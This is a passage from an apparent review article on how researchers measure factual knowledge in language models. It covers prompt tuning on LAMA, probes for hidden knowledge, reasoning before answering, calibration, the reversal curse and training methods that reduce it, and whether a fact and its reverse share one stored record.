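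The team then ran searches of this kind on a network with BERT's design but random parameters, which can't contain any facts. The searches still found prompts that produced some right answers, because the facts used for tuning and the facts in LAMA share patterns. To see how strong the patterns were, the team trained a simple classifier that only counts words in the subject's name. It scored 62.0% on manufacturers, for example by learning that things with "Chevrolet" in their names come from Chevrolet. These are the results by type of relation, in per cent:

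| Relations | Hand-written template | Tuned vectors | Word counts, no language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 68.0 | 59.6 | 0.3 |
| Many-to-one | 32.4 | 54.1 | 28.6 |
| Many-to-many | 24.7 | 40.1 | 21.8 |
| All | 31.1 | 48.6 | 24.6 |

Tuning raised scores only where word counts could also predict answers. It lowered scores on capitals, where knowing one country's capital doesn't help with another's. Some of the gain was probably real, because the tuned vectors also beat earlier prompts on questions that the random networks couldn't answer. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of the field, suggests that tuned prompts may score higher because they are closer to the model's training text or because they fit the distribution of facts in the test. Only the first explanation would tighten the lower bound on what the model knows.

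### Many examples and fluent sentences

Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025) tested next-token models without templates in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*. They gave each model a list of subjects and objects, such as "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein", and the model had to infer that the numbers are birth years and continue with 1879. Because the prompt doesn't state the relation in words, nobody can tune its wording to favour certain answers.

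The method needs many examples. When the prompt gave only Einstein's birth year before the physicist Peter Grünberg's name, Llama 2 7B output 2007, the year Grünberg won the Nobel Prize. With four birth years in the prompt, it output the correct year, 1939, but when three of the four were wrong, it output 2007 again.

Across four open models, the method extracted 61% of the facts on average, compared with 45% for hand-written templates and 32% for mined ones. When the models chose from 100 options, the method's lead over hand-written templates fell from 16 points to seven (78% against 71%). Much of the lead therefore came from showing the models what an answer should look like. The examples may also show the models which answers are common. In LAMA's "native language" relation, 60% of the answers are French, so a list of examples would mostly show French speakers.

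Clumsy prompts can also lower scores in languages other than English. The multilingual version of LAMA translates templates and names separately and then joins them, which often produces bad grammar. The Russian template, for instance, uses the masculine form of "was born", so it is ungrammatical for a woman such as the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* compared these prompts with whole sentences translated by Google Translate. With the whole-sentence translations, Llama 2 7B's score rose from 57.9% to 67.0% in Czech, from 51.2% to 58.6% in Russian and from 48.8% to 52.5% in Ukrainian. In Croatian it stayed at about 70%.

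Part of the gain may come from clues in the fluent prompts. The software translated each sentence with its answer, and the researchers then cut off the answer. In Czech, "in France" is "ve Francii" but "in Germany" is "v Německu", so the leftover preposition can help a model choose between countries.

### Hidden knowledge

A better prompt can only show what a model is able to produce. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether models also contain facts that they don't produce, and gave this "hidden knowledge" a definition that researchers can test. For each question they collect right answers and plausible wrong ones and give every answer a score S. The model's knowledge of the fact is

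K = (number of pairs in which S(right answer) > S(wrong answer)) / (number of pairs)

K is 1 if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and about 0.5 if the scores are random. An external score uses only the probabilities the model gives to its output. An internal score can also use the model's hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

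The team used three external scores. Two were the probability of the answer given the question, with and without an adjustment for length. The third was the probability the model assigned to "yes" when shown an answer and asked whether it was correct. The internal score came from a probe, a small linear classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's hidden state.

In one example, the question is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B's candidate answers included two right ones ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by probability got three pairs right, because "BMW" came first with 76%. Asking Gemma whether each answer was correct got five right, and the probe got all eight.

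The full study used three models with seven to nine billion parameters and about 1,700 questions for each. The team sampled 1,000 answers per question and added the right answer if it was not among them. The probe gave a higher K than any external score for every model and relation. The gap averaged 40%, and was 57% for Gemma 2 and 14% for Llama 3 8B. These are relative differences in K, so a 40% gap could mean a K of 0.7 instead of 0.5. It does not mean that the model contains 40% more facts. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

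A trained probe may contribute knowledge of its own, as the tuned prompts did, so Gekhman and colleagues took several precautions. They removed the test questions from the training set and, for marriages, made sure that nobody was a subject in one set and an object in the other. They trained the probe mostly on questions that the model could answer, pairing the right answer with a wrong one that the model had produced. Otherwise the probe might have learned to detect unlikely answers, or questions that are hard for the model. K also compares answers to the same question, so a probe cannot raise it just by recognising easy questions.

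These precautions don't rule out a probe that happens to give higher scores to names the model rarely produces. Such a probe would seem to find hidden knowledge, because the only answers the team added from outside the samples were correct. The samples contain many improbable wrong answers, which partly guards against this. Adding wrong names from outside the samples, such as the author of a different book, would be a more direct check.

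Repeated sampling can manufacture right answers too. If a model picks a capital at random from 200, the chance that at least one of n attempts is right is

1 − (199/200)ⁿ

This chance is 39% for 100 attempts and 99% for 1,000. The team therefore avoided capitals and chose spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, which are harder to guess. At least one of the 1,000 samples was right for 44.3% of the questions, compared with 21.2% for the model's single most probable answer (chosen token by token). Even so, the team suggests that many of the extra right answers were guesses. Using the probe to choose among the samples raised accuracy to only 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

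### Reasoning before answering

Many recent models can write out intermediate text, usually called reasoning or thinking, before they answer. This obviously helps with arithmetic, but it is less clear why it should help with a single fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the club where the band Oasis played its first show. They gave each model the Wikipedia passage up to the answer and asked it to continue, or replaced the last sentence with a question. They counted a fact as stored if most of the model's gradable answers to either prompt were right. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions without the passage, two asking for the object and two for the subject.

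GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. With reasoning, they failed to recall 11% or 12%. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the model had stored but could not otherwise recall, and at most 20% of those it had not stored. This suggests that reasoning mostly helps a model retrieve facts, though a model that hasn't stored a fact may also have fewer related facts to reason from.

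The case for an undercount is much weaker for small models. The one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of the facts, while the 27-billion-parameter version failed to store 23%. The storage test is also lenient, because a model that has memorised the Wikipedia paragraph will pass it. "Stored" here therefore requires little more than meeting the continuation standard.

Reasoning helped most with questions that ask for the subject. It raised GPT-5's recall of stored facts by 19 points on these reverse questions and by 12 points on direct ones, cutting the gap from nine points to two. When models chose from four options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, even without reasoning. This suggests the models had learned a link they struggled to use in reverse. But a model can also choose correctly by elimination, as on BEAR, so a correct choice is weaker evidence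 of knowledge than a correct answer produced without options.

Reasoning might help only by making a model's answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right. Calderon and colleagues tested this by sampling eight answers to each question. Variety alone would make a model more likely to get at least one answer right, but not nearly all of them. With reasoning, both outcomes became more common in most of the models trained to reason. The Gemma 3 models with at least four billion parameters, which reasoned only because the prompt told them to, more often got at least one answer right but less often got nearly all of them right, so their extra successes may be mostly luck.

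Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the mechanism by switching reasoning on and off in the same models. They found two effects in Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of which does not depend on the content of the reasoning. When they replaced the reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on a set of short factual questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the extra computation itself seems to be useful.

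The other effect comes from recalling related facts. Without reasoning, the model named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. The team extracted such facts, deleted any statement that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning turned off. This helped more than meaningless text of similar length. But a model that counts along a list of kings has partly worked out the answer, so if a completion test allows reasoning, a correct answer may be an inference rather than a stored triple.

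Reasoning can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On the same questions, 41.4% of answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, but only 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a gap remained when the team compared attempts at the same question.

### Confident and uncertain mistakes

Suppose two models choose among five towns and both name Sliema as the capital of Malta. One gives Sliema a probability of 95% and Valletta 1%, while the other gives Sliema 30% and Valletta 28%. Both mistakes lower accuracy equally, but a slightly different template could easily change the second model's answer to Valletta, much as the wording changed BERT's answer about DirectX. The first model is more likely to have learned something false or formed a strong association with the wrong town.

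This interpretation depends on the model being calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated model gives a set of answers 80% confidence, four in five of them are correct. Kissling and colleagues measured calibration on BEAR by converting the scores of the candidate statements into probabilities that add up to 1. They sorted the answers into 20 equal groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. Most models were overconfident. The average gap was 8.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B, but 45.4 for BERT-base, so a confident mistake by BERT is weak evidence about what it has learned.

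Using several wordings made the confidence scores more reliable. The team asked about each fact with five templates and averaged the confidence in the final answer, counting zero for any template that gave a different answer. If three templates give "Valletta" with 90% confidence each and two give "Sliema", the confidence in Valletta is 0.9 × 3/5 = 54%. This reduced the gap to 4.8 points for Llama and 3.4 for Qwen, but BERT-base's gap was still 21.8 points.

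Calibration doesn't distinguish partial knowledge from a good guess. A model that knows only that Malta's capital is one of three towns may give each a probability of one third. If it is right a third of the time on such questions, it is perfectly calibrated on them, but it has not learned the capital.

### Knowing the fact but not the code

Forgotten codes could account for much of the gap between Ranaldi and colleagues' DBpedia and Wikidata scores, so a model that fails on (Q233, P36, ___) may still have learned Malta's capital. A researcher can find the cause of a failure by testing each step separately:

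| Step | SV? test | ?VO test |
|---|---|---|
| Read the given item | Q233 → Malta | Q23800 → Valletta |
| Read the relation | P36 → capital | P36 → capital |
| Recall the fact | Malta → Valletta | Valletta → Malta |
| Write the answer's code | Valletta → Q23800 | Malta → Q233 |

A model that passes all four steps but fails the full test has trouble combining them, and letting it reason may help because it can write down each intermediate result. If the researcher only wants to know whether the model has learned the fact, it is simpler to accept the name "Valletta" and let software look up the code. DBpedia's readable URIs remove most of this difficulty, but the model still has to reproduce their exact spelling.

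### Showing that a fact is absent

A failure can have many causes, so a researcher needs several kinds of failure to conclude that a model lacks a fact. Calderon and colleagues' storage test is a useful start because the passage gives the model a good chance to continue correctly. But reasoning still produced the right answer for some facts that failed the test, so it isn't conclusive. The model should also fail with different wordings, with worked examples, in both directions and after reasoning. It should pass the same tests on other facts with the same relation, which would show that the prompts work.

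The last step is to check whether the right answer leaves any trace in the model's scores. For a single fact this is nearly impossible, because a right answer can land high or low among the wrong ones by luck. For a group of facts it is feasible. If a model has learned nothing about 100 facts, each right answer falls at a random position among the wrong ones, so K averages 0.5 with a standard error of about

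0.29 / √100 = 0.029

where 0.29 is the standard deviation of a random position between 0 and 1. An average of 0.6 would then be more than three standard errors too high to be luck. It could still reflect clues in the subjects' names, so the researcher should compare it with the average for similar facts that the model can't have learned, such as marriages that took place after its training text ended. If the averages are the same, and the model also fails the other tests, it has probably not learned the facts.

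## Whether a fact recalled in one direction can be recalled in the other

If a model stores Malta's capital as a relation between Malta and Valletta, it should be able to complete both "The capital of Malta is ___" and "Valletta is the capital of ___". If it has only memorised the words "The capital of Malta is Valletta", it should complete the first and fail the second. It may also have stored the relation but be unable to retrieve it easily when given Valletta, as the undercount view would suggest. Paired SV? and ?VO tests on the same fact therefore bear directly on the dispute, provided the relation is close to one-to-one. Otherwise, a difference in the number of correct answers could itself produce a gap between the two directions.

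Failure in one direction is more informative than success in both. A loose association between "Malta" and "Valletta", like the one fastText learns, has no direction, so it could produce both answers without any knowledge of the relation.

### Invented people and real parents

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, wanted facts that a model had met in only one order, so they invented some. They paired made-up names with made-up descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington and "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, which means that they continued its training on a small set of new text. One group of 30 facts always put the name first, and another 30 always put the description first. The model saw a third group in both orders, to teach it that such facts can be turned around. Each fact came in many paraphrases, and the test prompts used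 wordings that were not in the training set. These are the results for the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, in per cent:

| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a whole description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.

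A score of zero could hide partial learning, so the team also compared the probability the model gave to the right name with the probability it gave to a random one. Across 12 fine-tuned models of four sizes, they found no significant difference in any model. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the right name and −10.28 for a random one. Different training settings, a larger dataset and a switch to Llama 1 didn't help either. Yet when the fact was in the prompt, models reversed it easily. The models could therefore see that the two sentences were equivalent, but they couldn't reverse facts learned in training.

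The effect also appeared with instructions. Llama 1 models trained on lines of the form "Answer this question with this answer" correctly answered more than 80% of held-out questions. Models trained on instructions that put the answer before the question got less than 7% right.

Berglund and colleagues tested recall of real facts by asking GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities. It answered correctly 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they named the parent and asked for the child, GPT-4 gave the right answer at least once in ten attempts for 33% of these pairs. By the scoring they used to compare models, the figure was 28%. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son.

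The 33% covers only the pairs that GPT-4 got right in the other direction, so the matching forward score is 100%, not 79%. Choosing pairs this way exaggerates the gap, because it leaves out those where GPT-4 could name the child from the parent but not the parent from the child. The team called this evidence tentative, since they didn't know what text GPT-4 had trained on. GPT-4 might also have been trained to avoid questions about private individuals, though the Llama 1 models had no such training and showed the same pattern. Most of the parents are also far less famous than their children, which could by itself lower the reverse score.

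### What next-token training leaves untouched

Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, show why the gap arises in a model with a single layer. Such a model can be described by a table Y. The entry Y[C, A] is the support that seeing word A gives to predicting word C. To predict a word, the model adds up the columns for the words it can see, weighted by the attention α that it pays to each, and converts the totals into probabilities:

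score(C) = Σₖ αₖ × Y[C, xₖ]

Suppose the vocabulary is Malta, Valletta, Italy and Rome, every entry starts at zero, and the training text is just "Malta Valletta". The training then runs as follows:

1. The model sees "Malta" and predicts the next word. All four scores are zero, so each word gets 25%.
2. The right word is "Valletta". Training raises Valletta's entry in the Malta column in proportion to 1 − 0.25 and lowers the other three in proportion to 0.25. With a step size of 1, the entries become 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25.
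3. The probability of "Valletta" after "Malta" is now e^0.75 / (e^0.75 + 3e^−0.25) ≈ 48%.
4. The Valletta column played no part in the prediction, because the model had not yet seen "Valletta". Its gradient is exactly zero, so the probability of "Malta" after "Valletta" is still 25%.

Jeon and colleagues prove that, with more training on the same text, the forward probability approaches 100% while the reverse probability stays at chance.

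Real documents give a model more practice at recalling a fact in reverse, because the text continues after the fact is stated. If a page states that the capital of Malta is Valletta and mentions Malta again two sentences later, the model gets some practice at predicting "Malta" with "Valletta" already in context. Berglund and colleagues point out that documents often give a fact in both orders. Their own training documents were single short sentences, which gave the model no such practice.

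*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) offers evidence that training on a fact in one order does not indirectly strengthen the other, although the many layers of large models might allow it. The evidence comes from pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters. An influence function estimates how much adding a text to a model's training data would raise or lower the probability of a given completion. For the completion "George Washington" after "The first President of the United States was", the most influential texts consistently mentioned the office before the name.

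The researchers then wrote test sentences about an invented country, the Republic of Astrobia, and its first president, Zorald Pfaff. Rewording a sentence barely changed its influence as long as Pfaff's name came last, but the influence dropped when the name came first. Deleting the words about the presidency from the reversed sentence made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. The same effect appeared in translation. A text with English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations had an influence of 0.116 on translating English into Mandarin. When the Mandarin came first, the influence was 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin alone.

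The researchers suggest that a model's lower layers handle the words it has read and its upper layers handle the words it is about to predict. The model would then store "Malta" as a word to read separately from "Malta" as a word to predict, and updating one would not update the other. The researchers also warn that influence functions only estimate the effect of small changes to a finished model, so these estimates could miss an ability to reverse facts that develops over long training.

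Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, tested whether next-token models are bound to fail at recalling facts in reverse. They replaced names with abstract entities, each of which had its own list of learned numbers and no spelling. The model saw both directions of every fact about one set of entities but only one direction of each fact about a second set, and then had to supply the missing directions. Performance was measured by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the right answer's position in the model's ranking, so 1 is perfect. Ordinary next-token models scored between 0.81 and 0.98.

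These models had evidently learned the rule that one relation is the inverse of another and applied it to new entities. When the entities had names made of word pieces, standard next-token training no longer produced this result. Wang and Sun give two reasons. One is the split between an entity as something read and as something predicted. The other is that names overlap. If a and b are the model's internal representations of two entities, one training step changes a by

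Δa = −η (‖α‖² × g_a + (α · β) × g_b)

Here η is the step size, g_a and g_b are the gradients for the two entities, and α and β are the patterns of activity their names produce. The last term is zero only if the patterns don't overlap. For people called Mary Stone and Mary Smith they probably do, so learning about one also shifts what the model has stored about the other. A model that predicted the next entity's internal representation, instead of its spelling, reversed facts much better, but it did worse as more entities shared a first or last name.

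### Returning to the starting point

In *The Queen of England is not England's Queen*, Youssef, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) call a model coherent if it can get back to the subject from its own predicted object. A model could therefore be coherent but wrong, for example if it names Berlin as Malta's capital and then names Malta as the country whose capital is Berlin.

They measured this on the Wikidata facts in LAMA. In round 1, the model predicts an object from the subject, then a subject from that predicted object, and scores a point if it returns to the original subject. Round 2 starts from the object and works the other way. T5, a Google model that learns by filling gaps, did best in a version (SSM) whose extra training hid only names. The scores are in per cent:

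| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Average | Average with evidence paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 9.74 | 11.81 | 10.78 | 31.09 |
| T5-large, SSM version | 9.89 | 24.23 | 17.06 | 47.07 |
| T5, 3 billion parameters | 8.62 | 23.90 | 16.26 | 44.98 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B (next-token) | 0.44 | 12.85 | 6.65 | not tested |

Round 1 is usually harder because it ends with the vaguer question. A model that starts from the University of Bern and correctly answers "Bern" must then complete "___ is located in Bern" with that one university. The team removed the other right answers that LAMA lists, but LAMA doesn't list everything in Bern. Round 2 starts from Bern, and the model only has to name the city of whichever institution it gave. Sometimes the institution's name contains the answer, as with the University of Bern.

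The low averages are weak evidence that models store facts in only one direction. Most models were highly coherent on the one-to-one relations, although these had at most 747 facts. A model can also lose points because it doesn't know a fact. Suppose it knows in both directions that Rome is the capital of Italy, but doesn't know Malta's capital and guesses "Rome". When asked which country has Rome as its capital, it correctly answers "Italy" but loses the point for Malta.

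Scores also depend on the wording of the prompts. T5-base averaged 6.51% with the worst template for each relation and 31.69% with the best. Templates automatically tuned to elicit objects reduced BERT-base's round 1 score to 1.52%, which fits the earlier finding that tuning favours common objects.

The last column gives the scores when the prompt included a Wikipedia paragraph stating the fact. Scores roughly tripled, though the best model, T5-base, reached only 49.85%. Some of the gain may come from copying, since the paragraph contains the name the model has to return to.

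### Facts in a prompt and facts in many contexts

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on the invented celebrities with putting the whole training set in its prompt. Given a description, the model had to choose the right name from four. It got nearly all of them right with the facts in the prompt, but scored close to zero after fine-tuning. The original model chose at about chance level.

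Random guessing would get about a quarter right, so fine-tuning had made the model worse than chance. Lampinen and colleagues found that it always preferred names that had come last in the training sentences. The right answers were names that had always come first, so the model had never been trained to produce them. It had learned which names could be answers and ignored the description.

Fine-tuning did better when the facts formed part of a larger body of knowledge. The team took 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with nonsense, and wrote 2,200 short articles about them. For example, "gruds" are a type of "abmes", just as dogs are a type of mammal. After fine-tuning, the model could reverse some of these statements more often than chance, perhaps because other sentences in the articles gave it another route to the answer. If a model has learned that birds include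 eagles and that eagles have wings, it can use the wings to link eagles back to birds.

Most facts that a model learns in pretraining are of this second kind. They appear in many wordings and among related facts, and the famous ones probably appear in both orders. The gap between the two directions is much smaller for such facts. Twelve of the 13 models that Calderon and colleagues tested recalled fewer stored facts in reverse, but GPT-5's two scores were only about nine points apart. Because the gap disappeared in multiple-choice questions, the team considers the reversal curse mainly a problem of recall. GPT-4 scored 59% and 40% on the DBpedia triples, a much smaller gap than the 96.7% and 0.1% for invented celebrities.

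If a model fine-tuned on facts in one order can't recall them in the other, that kind of fine-tuning doesn't teach the reverse order. Whether the model can recall the capital of Malta in both directions depends on its pretraining data, which the experiment doesn't test. The gaps between directions are modest for pretrained facts, but the pretraining data may have included both orders, so this doesn't show that models can reverse what they learn.

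### Training methods that repair reversal

The most direct fix is to train the model on each fact in both orders. Lampinen and colleagues asked a model to write out rephrasings and reversals of each training sentence and added these to the fine-tuning data, which raised accuracy on the celebrities almost to the level reached with the facts in the prompt. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, used every training text twice, once forwards and once backwards, while keeping names intact. Their models did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount of computing. Both methods give the model practice at the reverse question, so they don't show that it can work out the reverse by itself.

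Another approach changes what the model learns to predict. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported about 80% accuracy on a reversal test for GLM, which is trained to fill in blanks, and 0% for Llama. A fine-tuning method designed to avoid the problem raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

Masked diffusion models take this approach and can also write text. In training, they restore words hidden at random anywhere in a passage, and they write by filling in a row of blanks over several steps. This training alone doesn't explain why they should pass a ?VO test, because hiding "Malta" in "Malta Valletta" teaches a model to fill a blank before "Valletta", whereas the test puts the blank after it.

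Jeon and colleagues' explanation uses the table Y from the earlier example. Training the model to restore "Malta" while "Valletta" is visible raises Malta's entry in the Valletta column, which next-token training never changes. The model uses that column whether the blank comes before or after "Valletta". The blank's position affects only how strongly the model attends to "Valletta", at least in designs that keep positions out of the words' own representations.

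They checked this with one-layer models trained on short sequences in one order. On ten-token sequences, the diffusion model scored 99.3% in the trained order and 43.1% in reverse, while the next-token model scored 99.8% and 0%. Altering how the diffusion model represents positions changed its reverse score as the theory predicted. The score fell to 11.5% when positions were added to the token embeddings and rose to 99.8% when position only added a constant to the attention score.

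They also fine-tuned full-size models on one direction of facts from T-REx, with these results in per cent:

| Model | Type | Trained order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Diffusion | 92.3 | 81.5 |
| Dream 7B | Diffusion | 83.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Next-token | 87.3 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Next-token | 89.8 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | Next-token | 100.0 | 0.0 |

The reversal curse still affects Qwen3.5, a small current model, when it learns a fact in only one order. Dream reversed fewer facts than LLaDA, possibly because its developers built it from a next-token model.

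Other studies disagree about how far diffusion models escape the problem. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found no reversal failure in one trained on invented people, whatever the amount of data, and it scored about 4% higher on reverse questions than on forward ones. He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, found a large failure in LLaDA. They trained it on 1,513 statements such as "A's parent is B" and on questions in the same direction:

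| Question | Direction | Right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | Trained | 92.00 |
| Whose child is A? | Trained | 24.45 |
| Who is B's child? | Reverse | 46.73 |
| Whose parent is B? | Reverse | 24.92 |

The second question runs in the trained direction, but LLaDA did worse on it than on one of the reverse questions. A low score on a single reverse prompt may therefore come from its wording as much as from its direction. He and colleagues tried to fix the failure by hiding names as whole units and adding some reversed statements, but this raised the two reverse scores by only about three points and one point.

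Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, kept the next-token objective and added sentences that state nothing new. Their reasoning is easiest to see in a small grid that records how strongly each name should lead to each other name. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" sets the entry from Alice to Bob to 1. If the grid is otherwise free, the simplest solution leaves everything else at 0, including the entry from Bob to Alice. Now add sentences that lead from Alice to Alice and from Bob to Bob:

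| | to Alice | to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| from Alice | 1 | 1 |
| from Bob | x | 1 |

Gradient descent tends towards solutions with a small nuclear norm, a measure of a grid's complexity. When x is at most 1, this grid's norm is √(4 + (x − 1)²), which is smallest at x = 1. The simplest grid that fits the three known entries therefore also has a 1 in the fourth, which represents the reverse fact. The team proves a version of this for a one-layer model.

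In practice, adding "The name of Alice is Alice" had no effect on reversal when they fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters on 100 invented couples, so they changed the wording. They trained the model to answer "Alice" to "The wife of Alice's husband is?" and "Bob" to "The name of Bob is?". It then correctly answered about half of the questions of the form "The wife of Bob is?", compared with almost none without the extra sentences.

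The result is fragile. Accuracy was close to 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers but about 10% when they were three tokens long. It also ranged from 12% to 55% depending on the strength of weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters small. The model sometimes learned to repeat the name in the question, answering that Bob's wife was Bob. The extra sentences also have "Alice" as the answer to a question about a wife, so the model did practise producing her name, though never when given Bob's.

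### One stored fact or two

A model that answers in both directions may have a single record of the fact or one for each direction. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked for the difference in models that training had cured of the reversal curse. They showed the models most facts in both directions and some only as "A > B", and tested the latter by asking for A given B. One method was ordinary masked training. The other put a copy of the sentence with a gap in it before the full sentence, so that a next-token model saw B before it had to predict A. The table gives reversal accuracy in per cent:

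| Dataset | Masked model | Next-token model with masked copies | Either method, if A is never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial relations | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

Standard next-token training scored close to zero. The first two columns don't cleanly compare methods, because on the last two datasets the masked model was BERT-large and the next-token model was Gemma 3 4B. The most important result is in the last column. Reversal fails completely if training never hides A, even though the model sees A and B together and can look in both directions. Learning to predict B from A is therefore not enough for reversal. On the artificial relations, hiding A was almost enough for the next-token model, but the masked model reversed facts reliably only when training sometimes hid B as well.

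The team also compared the models' internal states just before they answered "A > ___" and "B < ___". The states were far apart, whereas a single shared record might have made them closer to each other than to the states for unrelated facts. In the next-token model, a simple classifier given the difference between two states could not tell whether they came from a fact and its reverse or from two unrelated facts. In the masked model, it confused reversals mainly with other facts about the same entity. Coda-Forno and colleagues take this as a sign that a fact and its reverse are stored as separate entries, but note that their tests would miss a nonlinear link.

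The distances are weaker evidence than the masking result. The model is about to output "B" in one case and "A" in the other, so its states should differ even if both answers come from the same record.

Some models do seem to use one stored record of a fact to recall it in both directions. In *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained next-token models from scratch on 1,000 invented families. For half of the families, they left out every statement about who someone's father or mother was, but kept the statements about sons, daughters and spouses. The models then had to supply the missing parents. They failed when trained with little weight decay, but with more, some runs reached almost 100% accuracy while others still failed.

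In a successful model, a bilinear formula described the middle layers well. It scores how well a subject s and an object o fit a relation r:

f_r(s, o) = sᵀ M_r o

M_r is a table of numbers for the relation. Swapping the two entities and transposing the table (exchanging its rows and columns) gives the same score, sᵀ M_r o = oᵀ M_rᵀ s, so one table can work in both directions. When Kim and colleagues transposed the table for "husband", it worked well as a table for "wife" in the model that had learned to reverse facts and badly in one that had not.

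They also briefly fine-tuned models to give a different name for a woman's husband, then asked whose husband the new man was and who his children were. The edit worked whether or not a model had learned to reverse facts, but those that had usually gave the updated answers to these questions, while the others almost never did. Across the models, the accuracy of the bilinear formula predicted how well edits carried over to related facts (R² = 0.939). This is good evidence of shared storage, but only for small models trained on tidy artificial families. The team doesn't know whether large pretrained models contain such structures.

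Editing a fact in a next-token model often changes it in only one direction. Berglund and colleagues cite an earlier editing method with this limit and take it as a hint that models store the two directions separately. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) suggests that a diffusion model may instead be able to use the reverse link, but that an edit made from one side doesn't reach it. The paper proposes building edits from both sides of the statement.

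To separate one record from two in a large pretrained model, a researcher could run the family experiment on one-to-one facts that the model already answers in both directions and in several wordings. For example, the researcher would edit the model until it completes "The capital of Malta is ___" with "Oslo", without training on any sentence that puts Oslo first. The two hypotheses then predict different answers:

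| Question after the edit | One shared record | Two separate entries |
|---|---|---|
| Which city did the Maltese choose as their capital? | Oslo | Oslo |
| Oslo is the capital of ___ | Malta | Norway |
| Valletta is the capital of ___ | no longer Malta | Malta |

The first question tests whether the edit changed a fact and not just one sentence. Oslo is a better choice than Sliema because a model might link Sliema with Malta even without the edit. The researcher should also repeat the test with edits that start from the city and check that unrelated capitals haven't changed.

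The experiment needs some models known to share one entry between the two directions and others known to store them separately. The successful family models could serve as the first kind. To create the second, a researcher could teach a model invented facts that contradict each other, such as that the capital of country X is city Y, but Y is the capital of country Z. Such a model needs separate entries to give both answers, so editing one should not change the other.

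If an edit doesn't carry over, the editing method may be at fault, so the researcher should also try removing the fact by finding the smallest set of components whose removal stops the model from recalling Valletta when given Malta. The researcher can then check whether the model still recalls Malta when given Valletta. Elhelo and colleagues used a similar method to compare question formats. If the removal prevents recall in both directions but leaves other facts about Malta intact, the two directions share storage, even if an edit can change one without the other. If it prevents recall in only one direction, the two may still share components that the search left out, so the researcher should repeat the search starting from Valletta and check whether the two sets overlap more than the sets for unrelated capitals do.

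## What the effect of popularity shows

GPT-4's difficulty in naming celebrities from their parents may come partly from popularity instead of the direction of the question, because the parents are much less famous. Popularity affects most other completion tests too, with models usually doing better on triples about well-known people and places. Researchers disagree about why. Models may learn facts better when the training text repeats them, they may guess famous names, or they may store obscure facts equally well but have more trouble recalling them.

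### Ways to measure popularity

The easiest measure of popularity is the number of triples that mention an item. Ranaldi and colleagues used a version of this, and Giordano and Razniewski counted the statements on an item's Wikidata page. Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *A Graph Perspective to Probe Structural Patterns of Knowledge*, counted an item's links to others in the graph. All of these measures depend on what editors and software have entered. For example, a village that few people read about can have many triples because there is a separate one for its population at every census.

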